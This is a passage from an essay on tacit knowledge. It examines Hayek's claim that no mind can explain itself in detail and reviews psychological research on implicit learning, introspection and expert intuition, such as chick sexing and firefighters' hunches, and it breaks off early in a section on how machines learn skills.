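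Hayek thought that explaining something was the same process. To explain why a kettle boiled over, we take things whose behaviour we already know, such as water, a flame and a lid, and work out what they do together. We can then say what the result depended on and what would have happened with a lower flame.

### The principle and the detail

Because every model leaves something out, Hayek distinguished an explanation of the principle, which describes how a kind of thing works in general, from an explanation of the detail, which would allow us to predict a particular case. Someone who understands clockwork can explain why the hands turn at a steady speed, but cannot say exactly how fast a clock will run until it is built. The difference is one of degree, because adding detail to a model makes it fit one case more closely but apply to fewer others.

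We can usually add as much detail to an explanation as we need, but sometimes there is too much to measure. A physicist may know exactly how waves form and travel and still be unable to predict the shape of the next wave at a particular place in the ocean. Hayek hoped people would keep pushing back practical limits like this one, but he thought there was also an absolute limit on the mind's ability to explain itself.

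That limit did not apply to the principle on which the mind works, which Hayek believed his book had outlined. According to *The Road to Servomechanisms* (Oliva, 2015), Hayek relied on negative feedback to explain in principle how purposive behaviour arises. He took the concept from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. A thermostat uses negative feedback when it turns the heating on because the room is too cold, and a person uses it when they correct the path of their hand while reaching for a cup. This helps explain how people can pursue aims at all, but not why a particular person has a particular aim at a given moment.

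### Why a mind could not explain its equal

Hayek's argument for the absolute limit runs as follows:

1. To explain something in detail, a mind has to form a model of it.
2. Forming a model means classifying many elements together.
3. Anything that classifies must be more complex than the things it classifies.
4. So a mind can explain in detail only things that are less complex than itself.
5. No mind is less complex than itself, or than another mind of equal complexity.
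6. So no mind can explain itself, or an equally complex mind, in detail.

Hayek added that a more complex brain might be able to explain ours, but that it could not fully explain itself either.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that a classifier must be more complex than what it classifies. Hayek expected most people to find this plausible, but he thought a claim with such large consequences needed a stricter proof, which he tried to give by counting.

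### Ten yes-or-no headings

Suppose a machine sorts library books under ten yes-or-no headings, such as whether a book is a novel, whether it is in English and whether it has pictures. Hayek measured an object's complexity by the number of headings that apply to it, so each book has a complexity of 10. Each heading doubles the number of possible combinations, so ten headings give 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A machine that responds differently to each combination therefore needs 1,024 different responses, and Hayek took that number as the machine's complexity. With twenty headings, each book would have a complexity of 20, and the machine would have a complexity of more than a million.

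For *n* headings, the number of combinations is 2ⁿ. Hayek's book mistakenly gives 2ⁿ⁺¹, which would be 2,048 for ten headings, and the Czech translation, *Sensory Order* (2025), repeats the error. This does not affect the argument, because either number is far larger than *n*. Hayek also considered headings with more than two possible answers. Five headings with four answers each give 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations, the same number as ten headings with two answers each, although each book being classified belongs to only five classes.

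The main difficulty is that Hayek measured the complexity of the book and the machine differently. He counted the 10 facts that the machine records about one book, but for the machine he counted the 1,024 kinds of book it can tell apart. Suppose the machine has ten lamps, one for each heading, and a lamp lights up when the answer is yes. The lamps can form 1,024 patterns, but ten yes-or-no facts are enough to describe any one of them. Likewise, there are 1,024 kinds of book, and ten facts are enough to describe each kind. By either measure, the books and the lamps are equally complex. The machine also needs some means of switching the lamps on, but Hayek's count doesn't show that this would make it a hundred times more complex than a book.

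Hayek's own illustrations have the same problem. He pointed out that an object has only one length, while a machine that sorts objects by length must be able to respond to many. But a simple gauge can do this with a stop that slides until it touches the object. The stop can be in many positions, just as objects can have many lengths, but it is in only one position at a time.

He also described a calculating machine that can show no number higher than 999,999,999. There are 500 million pairs of different numbers that add up to that total, 499,999,999 pairs that add up to one less, and so on. In all, there are 250,000,000,000,000,000 such pairs, so the machine cannot display the number of additions it can perform. This is because the number has eighteen digits and the display has room for nine, but a clerk could work it out on the same machine in two halves and write them side by side.

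A more modest argument does succeed. Suppose a mind that can be in 1,024 states tries to represent the precise state of its twin. It needs a different state for each of the twin's states, which leaves none for noticing that it is raining or for thinking about the twin. So no mind can have a complete picture of itself, or of a mind with as many possible states, and do anything else at the same time.

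Hayek seems to have had something like this in mind when he called the idea of a mind explaining itself "a logical contradiction". He thought such an explanation would require us, "at any one moment of time", both to act on some knowledge and to know what had determined that knowledge. But people do not have to do both at once. A chess player, for example, can make a move and work out the next day why she made it.

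### The machine that Hayek allowed

Hayek wrote that this limit holds only as long as the human brain itself does the explaining. People who understood the principle on which the brain works might be able to build a machine that fully reproduced what a brain does and predicted how it would act in different circumstances. He admitted that this sounds paradoxical, but people already built calculating machines to solve problems that nobody had solved, and could predict only that the answers would agree with the principles on which the machines worked.

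Some of Hayek's defenders overlook his concession that a machine able to explain the mind in detail is logically possible. *Hayek’s Terra Incognita of the Mind* credits him with the claim that neither man nor machine can ever predict the human mind, and uses his theory to defend the market. But if such a machine is logically possible, logic rules out, at most, a mind producing a detailed explanation of itself unaided. A defender might answer that Hayek called the machine only a logical possibility and that nobody may ever build one, but this conclusion requires only that the machine be logically possible.

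It is less clear what people would learn from such a machine. Suppose it printed a million pages on why the chess player had moved her bishop. Nobody could take in the whole printout, and readers might understand the machine only in principle, just as engineers may know how they trained a neural network without knowing why it gave a particular answer. But readers could look up the page they needed. The player's knowledge would then be explicit, even though nobody, including her, could keep all of it in mind.

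Hayek also thought that social scientists have to start from people's wishes and beliefs, because people would never be able to replace statements about these with statements about nerve impulses. This supports methodological dualism, the view that the study of human action needs different methods from physics. Mises had also defended that view, and *Hayek, Gödel, and the case for methodological dualism* (Van Den Hauwe, 2011) finds that Hayek's arguments strengthen the case for it. *The Anti-Naturalistic Legacy of Menger and Mises* (Szafruga, 2019) similarly argues that Hayek's theory of the mind gave dualism a sound foundation.

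*Scientific hermeneutics* (2008) goes further, arguing against the economists Bruce Caldwell and Viktor Vanberg that Hayek's reasoning shows methodological dualism to be logically necessary. That is hard to reconcile with Hayek's exception. If a machine could predict from nerve impulses that a cannery's manager would switch from tin to glass, explaining the switch by what the manager wanted would be convenient but not necessary. In practice, no economist today can do without such explanations, and this does not depend on Hayek's counting.

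Hayek could also have argued from emergence, the idea that a whole can have properties its parts lack because of how they are arranged. Lewis (2017) thinks that Hayek's psychology already contained the concepts he needed for this argument. The argument would not have required him to show that a classifier is more complex than what it classifies.

### Rules that guide conscious thought

Ten years later, Hayek reached a similar conclusion in another way. Most of *Rules, Perception and Intelligibility* is about rules that people follow without stating them. At the end, he wrote that he thought people could never state all the rules that guide them, though he admitted he had no strict proof.

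Hayek argued that people understand one another only because the same rules govern their minds. If a speaker puts some of those rules into words, the hearers need rules to understand the words. Hayek thought the same was true of a person thinking alone. If people had to be conscious of every rule that guided their thinking, they would need further conscious rules for using those, and so on without end. Some rules must therefore guide conscious thought from outside it. Hayek called these rules "supra-conscious" because he pictured them as above conscious thought and directing it, whereas people usually picture the unconscious as lying below. His argument resembles Ryle's regress, although Ryle used his to show that knowing how is not a matter of knowing rules.

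Moral rules often work like this. Hayek noted that once such rules have become part of someone's nature, some choices never occur to that person. For example, a man who is short of money may consider selling his car, working longer hours or asking a friend for a loan, but he does not consider stealing the friend's wallet. The rule against stealing has limited his choices without his thinking about it.

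He could state that rule if asked. This is consistent with Hayek's conclusion, which was that there are always some rules a mind cannot state in its present condition, not that there are particular rules nobody can ever state. In the same way, someone mopping a floor is always standing on part of it, but can mop every part by moving about. Hayek thought that when a mind learns to state one of its guiding rules, it has acquired further rules that make this possible and that it cannot yet state.

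This argument is more convincing than the one about complexity, but it establishes less. It gives us reason to think that nobody can list every rule they are following, since they follow some rules in making the list. It does not identify any rule that must stay off the list or apply to observers. A friend, for example, may notice that the man never thought of asking his parents for money, and may be able to say why.

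### The comparison with Gödel

Hayek compared his conclusion with a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems, in which mathematicians derive statements from axioms by fixed rules. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic contains statements about numbers that nobody can prove or disprove within the system. Mathematicians can add one of these statements as a new axiom, but the larger system will contain other statements that nobody can prove or disprove within it. Hayek suggested that Gödel's theorem was a special case of a more general principle, that some of the rules governing any conscious process must remain unstated.

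A larger formal system can settle what a smaller one left open, but it leaves something open itself. This resembles Hayek's view that a mind needs further rules to state the ones it has. But the rules of a formal system are all explicit, and its limit is that it cannot prove certain statements. Gödel's method depends on describing those rules in arithmetic. He gave every formula a number, so that statements about proofs became statements about numbers. A formal system can therefore describe its own rules completely, which Hayek thought a mind could not do.

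Van Den Hauwe concludes that the relationship between Hayek's thesis and Gödel's theorem is an analogy or a metaphor. That seems right, and it does little to weaken Hayek's argument about rules, which does not rely on the theorem.

Other writers have used Gödel's theorem to argue that human minds are not machines. Krajewski (1988), in *Did Gödel prove that we are not machines*, notes that a computer might reproduce the results of human thinking without thinking as people do. If people could prove even one theorem that no computer could, that would refute both the claim that computers can think as we do and the weaker claim that they can match our results. Gödel's theorem does not show that people can do this, because it concerns what each formal system leaves undecided, and a different system may decide it. Van Den Hauwe also thinks it highly questionable to read Hayek as denying that the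 mind is a machine. Hayek's exception for a machine that reproduces the brain's action is a good reason to agree.

### Programs that contain their own description

If a complete self-description were impossible for anything, it should be impossible for a computer program. The description would seem to need a description of itself, which would need another, and so on. Hayek used a regress like this to argue that science can never be finished, because a complete picture of the world would have to include a picture of that picture.

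Programmers can avoid the regress with a trick that also works in English. Consider this instruction:

*Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

Anyone who obeys it will write out exactly the same line. This causes no regress because the words appear twice, first as an instruction to follow and then as text to copy. Some programs print their own code in this way. The logician Stephen Kleene proved a theorem in 1938 that implies programs can also use their complete code in further calculations. So a thing can contain a full description of how it works without having to be more complex than itself.

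Universal machines are another problem for Hayek. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a machine that reads a description of any other computing machine from a tape and does, step by step, whatever that machine would do. In 1996 Yurii Rogozhin published one with only four internal states and six symbols. With enough tape and time, it can imitate a machine with millions of internal states.

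A defender of Hayek could object that the tape is part of the apparatus, and that the machine and its tape together are more complex than the machine they imitate. This is a fair point, but if notes also count as part of the apparatus, people might be able to explain a mind without a better brain, as long as they had more paper.

Another possible reply is that a program can contain its own code without being able to predict what it will do. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. This limits what programs can predict, including about themselves. However, Hayek described a different limit. He thought a more complex brain could explain ours, whereas Turing's result holds for every program, however complex.

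Hayek's best defence is probably that imitating something is different from explaining it. Someone could spend a lifetime carrying out the steps of Rogozhin's machine with a pencil and still understand nothing about the machine they were imitating. On this view, people explain something only when they grasp how its parts work together, and nobody could grasp a whole human brain in detail. That may well be true, but no single engineer understands every detail of an airliner either, and we do not usually conclude that people cannot explain how airliners fly.

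### Explanation by many people

People can write descriptions that are too large for any one of them to keep in mind. Engineers can explain an airliner because they divide the work and write down the results. Neuroscientists also divide the work and record their results when they study brains. In 2024 a large group of them published a map of the connections among about 140,000 nerve cells in a fruit fly's brain. Nobody could memorise the map, but anyone can look up a connection in it. However, the map does not explain what the fly does, and a human brain has about 600,000 times as many nerve cells.

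Hayek should have found this familiar, since his 1945 essay was about dispersed knowledge, and a detailed explanation of the brain might consist of such knowledge too. In *Hayek*, a sympathetic account, Marsh (2010) holds that each mind is permanently limited in how far it can understand its own workings, but also that people achieve far more with the help of society and its tools than any one mind could.

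By Hayek's own measure of complexity, a thousand researchers with their instruments and notebooks are more complex than the brain they study, because together they can respond to the world in many more ways than one brain can. His argument would then allow them to explain that brain, but not their whole research group in the same detail.

### One skill and the whole mind

Even if no mind could explain itself, people might still be able to put each of their skills into words, because a single skill is much simpler than the mind that has it. Hayek discussed a similar objection, that we might fully explain one mental process even if we could not explain them all. He replied that the mind is a "whole" in the strict sense. On his theory, a mental event's connections with all the others determine what it is. The smell of coffee, for instance, might remind someone of breakfast, and breakfast of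 a childhood kitchen. A complete physical account of that smell would have to follow all these connections and so cover the entire mind.

This reply concerns only complete explanations in physical terms. Hayek accepted that we can also explain mental events by referring to others we know from experience, as people usually do when they teach a skill. A cook may tell a beginner to take the sauce off the heat when it feels as thick as cream. A beginner who has stirred cream will understand, although neither has a theory of touch. Observers can leave out even more. Doyle, for example, could describe how his riders balanced without knowing what else was going on in their minds.

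Neither of Hayek's arguments therefore shows that any particular skill cannot be put into words, even by the person who has it. The night watchman who used to be a welder might eventually describe everything he does with a torch, as long as he could rely on habits of speech that he had not yet described.

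## Sizing up a room: when a judgement without reasons is knowledge

Since the 1960s, psychologists have taught people something new and then asked them what they learned, to see how much of a skill people can describe. The results bear on how far to trust the host's sense that a room is tense.

### Learning a grammar from strings of letters

In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber had students memorise meaningless strings of letters. The students did not know that the strings came from a diagram of points connected by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. Anyone who follows the arrows from the start to an exit and writes down each letter produces a "grammatical" string. One such diagram allows strings such as MVT and MTTTVT.

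Reber then asked the students to judge whether new strings followed the same rules. *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) reports that the students classified 79 per cent of 44 strings correctly, well above chance, but could not say what the rules were. Reber concluded that they had worked out the grammar unconsciously and called this implicit learning.

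Shanks and St. John thought this conclusion was premature. Before deciding that people are unaware of what they have learned, an experimenter must ask about the knowledge they are actually using, and use a test sensitive enough to bring out everything they consciously know. Older research shows how an experimenter can ask about the wrong thing. In the 1950s, psychologists had people say whatever words came to mind, and murmured "umhmm" after every plural noun. People began to say more plural nouns but could not report the pattern. In 1961 Donelson Dulany found that they had been knowingly following a different rule, which nobody had asked them about. The rule was to stay with the same kind of thing, so someone who won approval with "emeralds" went on to "rubies", which is also plural.

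Reber's students may have been in the same position. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, argued that people could classify the strings just by remembering which pairs of letters they had seen. The people they tested recognised those pairs well, and rated only 3 of the 25 as less familiar than any new pair. They were good at rejecting strings that contained a new pair, but much worse at rejecting strings that combined familiar pairs in a forbidden order, which someone who had learned the grammar would also have rejected.

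In one experiment people studied strings of letters and then judged sequences of musical tones that followed the same diagram. Studying the letters made their judgements about 5 per cent more accurate, so they must have learned something more abstract than fragments such as pairs of letters. Shanks and St. John replied that it might be something simple that people could report, such as the fact that the first two symbols are never the same.

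The two sides also rely on different tests. *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge* points out that those who believe some knowledge is inaccessible usually ask people to describe what they learned, while their critics ask people to recognise it. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, found that people's judgements about parts of strings could account for how they classified whole strings, but the same people revealed less of this knowledge when they described it freely.

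Psychologists still disagree about whether such learning is unconscious. Paul Reber (2013), not to be confused with Arthur, attributes this disagreement to the difficulty of proving a negative, since a better test might always find some awareness. In 2016 Miguel Vadillo and colleagues reviewed 73 studies in which people searched for a target on a screen and became faster when a layout was repeated. Most individual tests had found no sign that people recognised the repeated layouts. But many of the studies were small, and the combined results showed that people recognised the layouts slightly more often than chance. Evidence for unconscious learning comes from amnesic patients such as H.M., who can still learn new skills.

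Whether knowledge is tacit depends less on whether people are aware of it than on whether they can state it. Someone who finds the letter pair VX familiar on seeing it, but would never have thought to mention it, is aware of the pair and still leaves it out of any description. The critics have therefore weakened the case for unconscious knowledge more than the case for knowledge that its holder cannot fully state. They have also shown that an observer can state much of this knowledge as a list of letter pairs. Their findings are a reason to be careful with Hayek's idea that people follow abstract rules without knowing them, because people who only remember examples can behave as if they knew a rule.

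### Running a sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, asked people to run a simulated sugar factory. On each turn a player chose how many workers to employ, and the computer reported how much sugar they had produced. The aim was to keep production at 9,000 tons. If workers are counted in hundreds and sugar in thousands of tons, the program followed this equation:

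new output = 2 × workers − previous output

On about two-thirds of the turns, it also added or subtracted 1,000 tons at random. Suppose the factory last made 6,000 tons and the player employs 700 workers. Without the random change, it makes 14 − 6 = 8, or 8,000 tons. A player who is happy with that and keeps the same workforce gets 14 − 8 = 6, or 6,000 tons, on the next turn.

With practice, people became better at controlling such systems but no better at answering written questions about them. When Berry and Broadbent explained how a system worked, people answered more questions correctly but did not control it any better. The people who controlled the systems best tended to do worse on the questions. This looked like good evidence for two separate kinds of learning.

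Dianne Berry later helped to find a simpler explanation. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, pointed out that good controllers keep the factory near its target, so they see much less of its behaviour than bad controllers do, and the questions covered the whole range. In two experiments, people who controlled the factory well had met fewer different situations, and people who had met more situations answered more questions correctly, though this pattern held only under certain conditions. The task was hard for everyone. In the first experiment, 38 students were on target, on average, in about 8 of their first 30 turns and 9 of the next 30.

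Shanks and St. John suggested that players learn what to do in particular situations, such as employing 800 workers when output is 6,000 tons. A player could know and report many such facts without being able to answer general questions about how the factory works.

### Giving the wrong reasons

People may also give a confident explanation that is false. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made this point in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, whose title reverses Polanyi's motto. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

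In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "Name a detergent." Memorising "ocean–moon" made them more likely to name Tide. Across eight such pairs, the share of expected answers rose from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could remember the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

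Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked why they did something often work out a plausible reason instead of looking inward. Their best evidence is that outsiders who only read about some of the experiments made much the same mistakes as the participants. If the participants had private knowledge of what influenced them, their answers should have been better than the outsiders'.

The experiments have limits, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. They had looked for situations in which people would be wrong. Some shoppers may have been embarrassed to admit choosing stockings by position, and some would have picked the right-hand pair anyway. People may also do better if they report their thoughts while they are having them, as the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon later argued. Still, the experiments show that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that someone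 knows how they reached a judgement. People can also be right about something and wrong about how they know it. The host, for example, may correctly sense a quarrel but wrongly think the silence was the clue.

### What experts leave out

Experts who teach their own procedures leave out a great deal. For a 2014 study, Maura Sullivan and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency operation to open a patient's airway through the neck, then compared what the surgeons said with a list of 46 steps. On average, the surgeons left out 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action, rather than just naming it, only 13 per cent of the time.

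Interviewers then took the surgeons through the operation. The surgeons described 44 per cent of the steps without prompting and 66 per cent with it. The sample was only three surgeons, but the improvement suggests that they could have stated much of what they had omitted. The researchers had compiled their list of steps by interviewing surgeons, so the study could not measure knowledge that no surgeon was able to describe.

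Different experts leave out different things when they describe how they work. In 1994 Chin-Jung Chao and Gavriel Salvendy found that combining several programmers' accounts recovered much more of the procedure than any one account did. So a colleague can sometimes supply knowledge that an expert seems unable to articulate.

### A glance at a teacher

If people often cannot say how they reached a judgement, others need some way of deciding whether to trust it. Many philosophers hold that a true judgement can be knowledge if the person reached it by a reliable method, even if they cannot describe the method. Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 with the example of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence of this ability. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York, and he is right. BonJour thought it would be irrational for Norman to trust this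 belief.

BonJour's objection is convincing, but Norman could answer it by keeping a record. After a hundred such beliefs had turned out true, he would have an excellent reason to trust the next one, although he still could not say how he arrived at it. People who size up a room can likewise have reasons to trust their impressions without knowing what produced them.

Impressions of strangers can be accurate. In 1993 Nalini Ambady and Robert Rosenthal showed nine students 30 seconds of silent clips of each of 13 university teachers and asked them to rate the teachers on qualities such as confidence and warmth. The average ratings correlated at 0.76 with end-of-term evaluations from the teachers' own students, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Ratings based on only six seconds of clips per teacher predicted the evaluations almost as well.

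A host cannot expect to do as well, because Ambady and Rosenthal averaged nine people's ratings, which cancels out many individual mistakes. The evaluations were also impressions, and when Bob Uttl and colleagues reviewed the research in 2017, they found essentially no relationship between evaluations and how much students learned. The students who watched the clips may have been good at predicting whom a class would like without knowing who teaches well. When Ambady and Rosenthal combined 38 earlier results on brief observation, covering many kinds of judgement, the average correlation was lower, at 0.39.

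### The commander who left the building

The psychologist Gary Klein tells of a fire lieutenant who led his crew into a single-storey house with a fire at the back, apparently in the kitchen. They sprayed water on it, but it flared up again. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong, without knowing what, and ordered everyone out. Moments later the floor they had been standing on collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he did not know about.

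The lieutenant attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. Klein questioned him in detail and found a more ordinary explanation. The living room was too hot for a small kitchen fire, the water had less effect than it should have, and the fire was too quiet because the floor was muffling it. These signs did not fit any pattern he knew.

This is a single story, and the lieutenant told it after he knew how it ended. Nisbett and Wilson's findings also apply to Klein's explanation, because heat and quiet are the sort of reasons that would seem plausible afterwards. But firefighters can check whether those signs indicate a fire below, even if the lieutenant didn't rely on them.

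Klein had spent his career admiring experts' intuitions, and Daniel Kahneman had spent his exposing people's errors. When Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to map their disagreements, they found to their surprise that they mostly agreed. Both accepted Simon's view that intuition is recognition. A situation contains a cue, the cue brings something back from memory, and that supplies the answer. On this view, an intuition can be skilled only under two conditions:

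- The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, even if the person cannot say what they are.
- The person must have had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice with prompt and clear feedback.

### A nurse, a poker player, an interviewer and a stock picker

Nurses who care for newborn babies can sometimes tell that a baby has a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive. In one study, nurses could not at first explain how they knew. Interviewers asked them about particular babies and compiled a list of signs. Some were not in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the list, and researchers turned it into a course for new nurses. Agreement among nurses is weaker evidence than a count of the infections they caught, but their judgements meet both conditions, because illness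 changes a baby in regular ways and the nurse soon finds out whether the baby was ill.

Poker also meets these conditions, although the feedback from a single hand is unreliable because luck can make a good bet lose or a bad one win. Players learn a lot only over thousands of hands. They get worse feedback on their reads of opponents, because a player who suspects a bluff but folds anyway usually doesn't see the other player's cards.

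A job interviewer is in a worse position, because how someone talks for half an hour is only loosely related to how they will work for the next five years, and the interviewer never learns how the rejected candidates would have done. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would succeed. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

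Interviews are more useful if employers put some of what they are looking for into words. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated that interviews correlated with later job performance at 0.42 when interviewers asked every candidate the same planned questions, and at 0.19 when they did not.

Stock pickers get plenty of feedback but can learn little from it. If public information showed that a share was about to rise, people would already have bought it and pushed up the price. Some stock pickers will still succeed by chance. If 1,000 people each have an even chance of beating the market in any year, about 31 will beat it five years running, and they may well think they have a gift. An analyst may also be good at judging whether a company will sell more cars and mistake this for an ability to judge whether its shares are cheap. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are skilled at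 some parts of their job and not at others.

Where cues are weak, a simple formula often does better than an expert because it treats the same facts the same way every time. Lewis Goldberg demonstrated this in 1970 with 29 clinicians who used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He worked out how much weight each clinician seemed to give each of 11 test scores and wrote this down as a formula, which the clinicians had not done themselves. When applied to new patients, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it came from.

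Whether a host can know the mood of a party without being able to give reasons depends on how well the host knows the guests. Faces and voices give regular signs of how people feel, and a host among friends has seen those signs many times. The host may also learn later whether the impression was right, for example when a friend telephones the next day to explain that two of the guests had quarrelled. With strangers, the host may never find out whether they were angry or only tired. The impression may be just as strong, but the host does not have much claim to know.

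### When prejudice feels like insight

Kahneman and Klein found no feeling that distinguishes a correct intuition from a mistaken one. Both just come to mind, and people tend to be confident when their information fits together, even if that information is poor. An interviewer who dislikes a candidate because of an accent may therefore have the same experience as a nurse who notices that a baby is ill.

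Nisbett and Wilson showed how easily people can mistake the causes of their own judgements. They made two films of a teacher with a European accent answering questions. He was warm in one and cold and intolerant in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Those who saw the cold version insisted that these features had made them like him less, when in fact their dislike of him had made the features irritating. An interviewer could make the opposite mistake and blame a candidate's "attitude" for a dislike that began with the accent.

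Experience can strengthen a prejudice rather than correct it. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which gave them the disease. Interviewers can also bring about what they expect. In 1974 Carl Word, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper found that white interviewers sat further away from black applicants, stumbled over their words more and ended the interviews sooner. They then trained interviewers to treat white applicants the same way, and those applicants performed worse. The experiments were small, but they show how an interviewer's own behaviour could produce what looks like evidence for a prejudice.

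An interviewer's confidence and past appointments are therefore not enough to show an employer whether the interviewer has insight. It would help to compare the interviewer's judgements with someone else's assessments of the candidates' later work, and to check whether the judgements are equally accurate for different groups of people.

### Sorting chicks

Egg farms want to get rid of male chicks as soon as they hatch, but the sexes look almost identical for about a month. Professional chick sexers open the chick's vent and look for less than a second at a bump about the size of a pinhead. They can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98 per cent accuracy. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that they say they often have no idea how they decide. The Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It's Sexy Friday* repeats one sexer's remark about a chick: "There was nothing there but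 I knew it was a cockerel."

Chick sexers have excellent reasons to trust themselves, although philosophers like the example because the sexers seem to have knowledge without reasons. Few professions meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions so well. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers a cent for each chick they got right and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, and they could settle a doubtful case by cutting the chick open.

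Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to put the skill into words. Irving Biederman had puzzled over a published set of pictures of male and female chicks, on and off, for almost twenty years without seeing the difference. He and Margaret Shiffrar asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the important part of each picture. They compared the circled parts and noticed that the bump was usually rounded in males and pointed or flat in females, and Carlson agreed with this description.

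They put this on a single sheet, with small drawings, and tested it on people who knew nothing about chicks. The novices looked at 18 pictures and got 60.5 per cent right. About half of them then spent a minute reading the sheet, and their score rose to 84 per cent. The others looked at the pictures again without instructions and did slightly worse than before. Five professionals scored 72 per cent. After reading the sheet, the novices also tended to get the same pictures wrong as the professionals. The correlation between the novices' and professionals' scores on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

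This result does not show that a minute's reading is better than 20 years' experience. The pictures included many rare types, and the professionals were used to live chicks, which they could press gently to see the bump change shape. Biederman and Shiffrar had also found their rule by studying the same pictures they used in the test, so it might have worked less well on new ones. The novices had not learned to hold a chick, open the vent and make the bump visible without injuring it.

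The sheet also helped least with the rare types, where the sexers' experience mattered most. The sexers said they took about two and a half months to reach 95 per cent accuracy, and then up to six years to learn these types, in which the shape of the bump can mislead. Biederman and Shiffrar thought an album of labelled pictures would speed this up. None of the professionals they interviewed had ever seen a picture of the types, though Canfield, a poultry scientist, had published the set in 1941.

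## How machines acquire skills that nobody can spell out

Biederman and Shiffrar found a rule for sexing chicks and wrote it down for novices. For decades programmers had to do much the same for computers, because they could make a machine do something only after somebody had worked out the steps. This suggested an argument about what machines would never be able to do:

1. People have some skills that they cannot put into words.
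2. A machine can do only what somebody has told it to do in words or code.
3. So no machine can have those skills.

The second premise predates electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage had designed but never finished, could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" but could not originate anything.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a programmer may know another way to get the same result. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, which is not how people play. But nobody knew another way to make a computer recognise a face or get a joke.

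### Asking experts for their rules

The argument gained support from expert systems, the leading approach to artificial intelligence in the 1980s. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, describes how developers interviewed experts, wrote down what they said as if-then rules, and had a computer apply them.

Some of these systems worked well. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, used about 500 rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. In a 1979 test, specialists who did not know the source of each recommendation approved 65 per cent of MYCIN's. None of the five Stanford faculty members in the test had an approval rate above 62.5 per cent. So doctors could state a good deal of what they knew.

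Getting the rules out of experts was slow, and Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of this work, called it the field's bottleneck. An expert would state a rule, the program would get a new case wrong, and the expert would remember an exception. Rules also went out of date. Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to check that customers' computer orders included the right parts. By 1987 it had more than 6,000 rules, and the staff changed about half of them every year. Anyone who knew the parts could have stated those rules, so keeping XCON up to date was closer to the problem Hayek described in 1945 than to Polanyi's.

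The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought the bottleneck would never go away. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart argued that beginners follow rules and experts do not. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor named, while an experienced driver responds to the whole situation without thinking about it. If an interviewer insists on a rule, the expert can only give the rules they learned as a beginner, and a program built on those rules will perform like a beginner.

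The brothers tested this by having Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, add up numbers he heard about once a second while he played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. He more than held his own. They tested only one player, and the result shows that good chess does not require deliberate calculation. Some rule might still describe what Kaplan's brain was doing.

In 2014 the economist David Autor named the difficulty "Polanyi's paradox" and used it to explain which jobs computers had taken over. Bookkeeping follows steps that a programmer can write down. Low-paid work such as cleaning hotel rooms and high-paid work such as persuading clients both call for judgement that nobody can fully describe, so computers had mostly replaced workers in the middle of the wage scale. Autor did not think the paradox was permanent, because engineers could simplify the machine's surroundings,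 as they do in warehouses, or let the machine learn from examples, though he found that learning gave uneven results.

Eleven years earlier, Autor and two colleagues had cited reading the handwriting on a cheque as a task that programmers could not reduce to rules. They were right, but banks already had machines that had learned from examples how to read cheques.

### Learning to tell a seven from a one

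In 1958, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described one of the simplest ways for a machine to learn. To tell a handwritten 7 from a 1, for example, a program divides every picture into the same grid of small squares and gives each square a weight, which starts at zero. To judge a picture, it adds up the weights of the squares that have ink in them and answers "seven" if the total is above zero and "one" otherwise. After a mistake, it adds 1 to the weight of every inked square if the picture was a seven, or subtracts 1 if it was a one.

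Two squares are enough to show how this works. One is at the top left, where a seven has its bar, and the other is lower down, where both figures have a stem.

| Picture | Squares with ink | Total | Answer | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | Bar and stem | 0 | One (wrong) | Bar 1, stem 1 |
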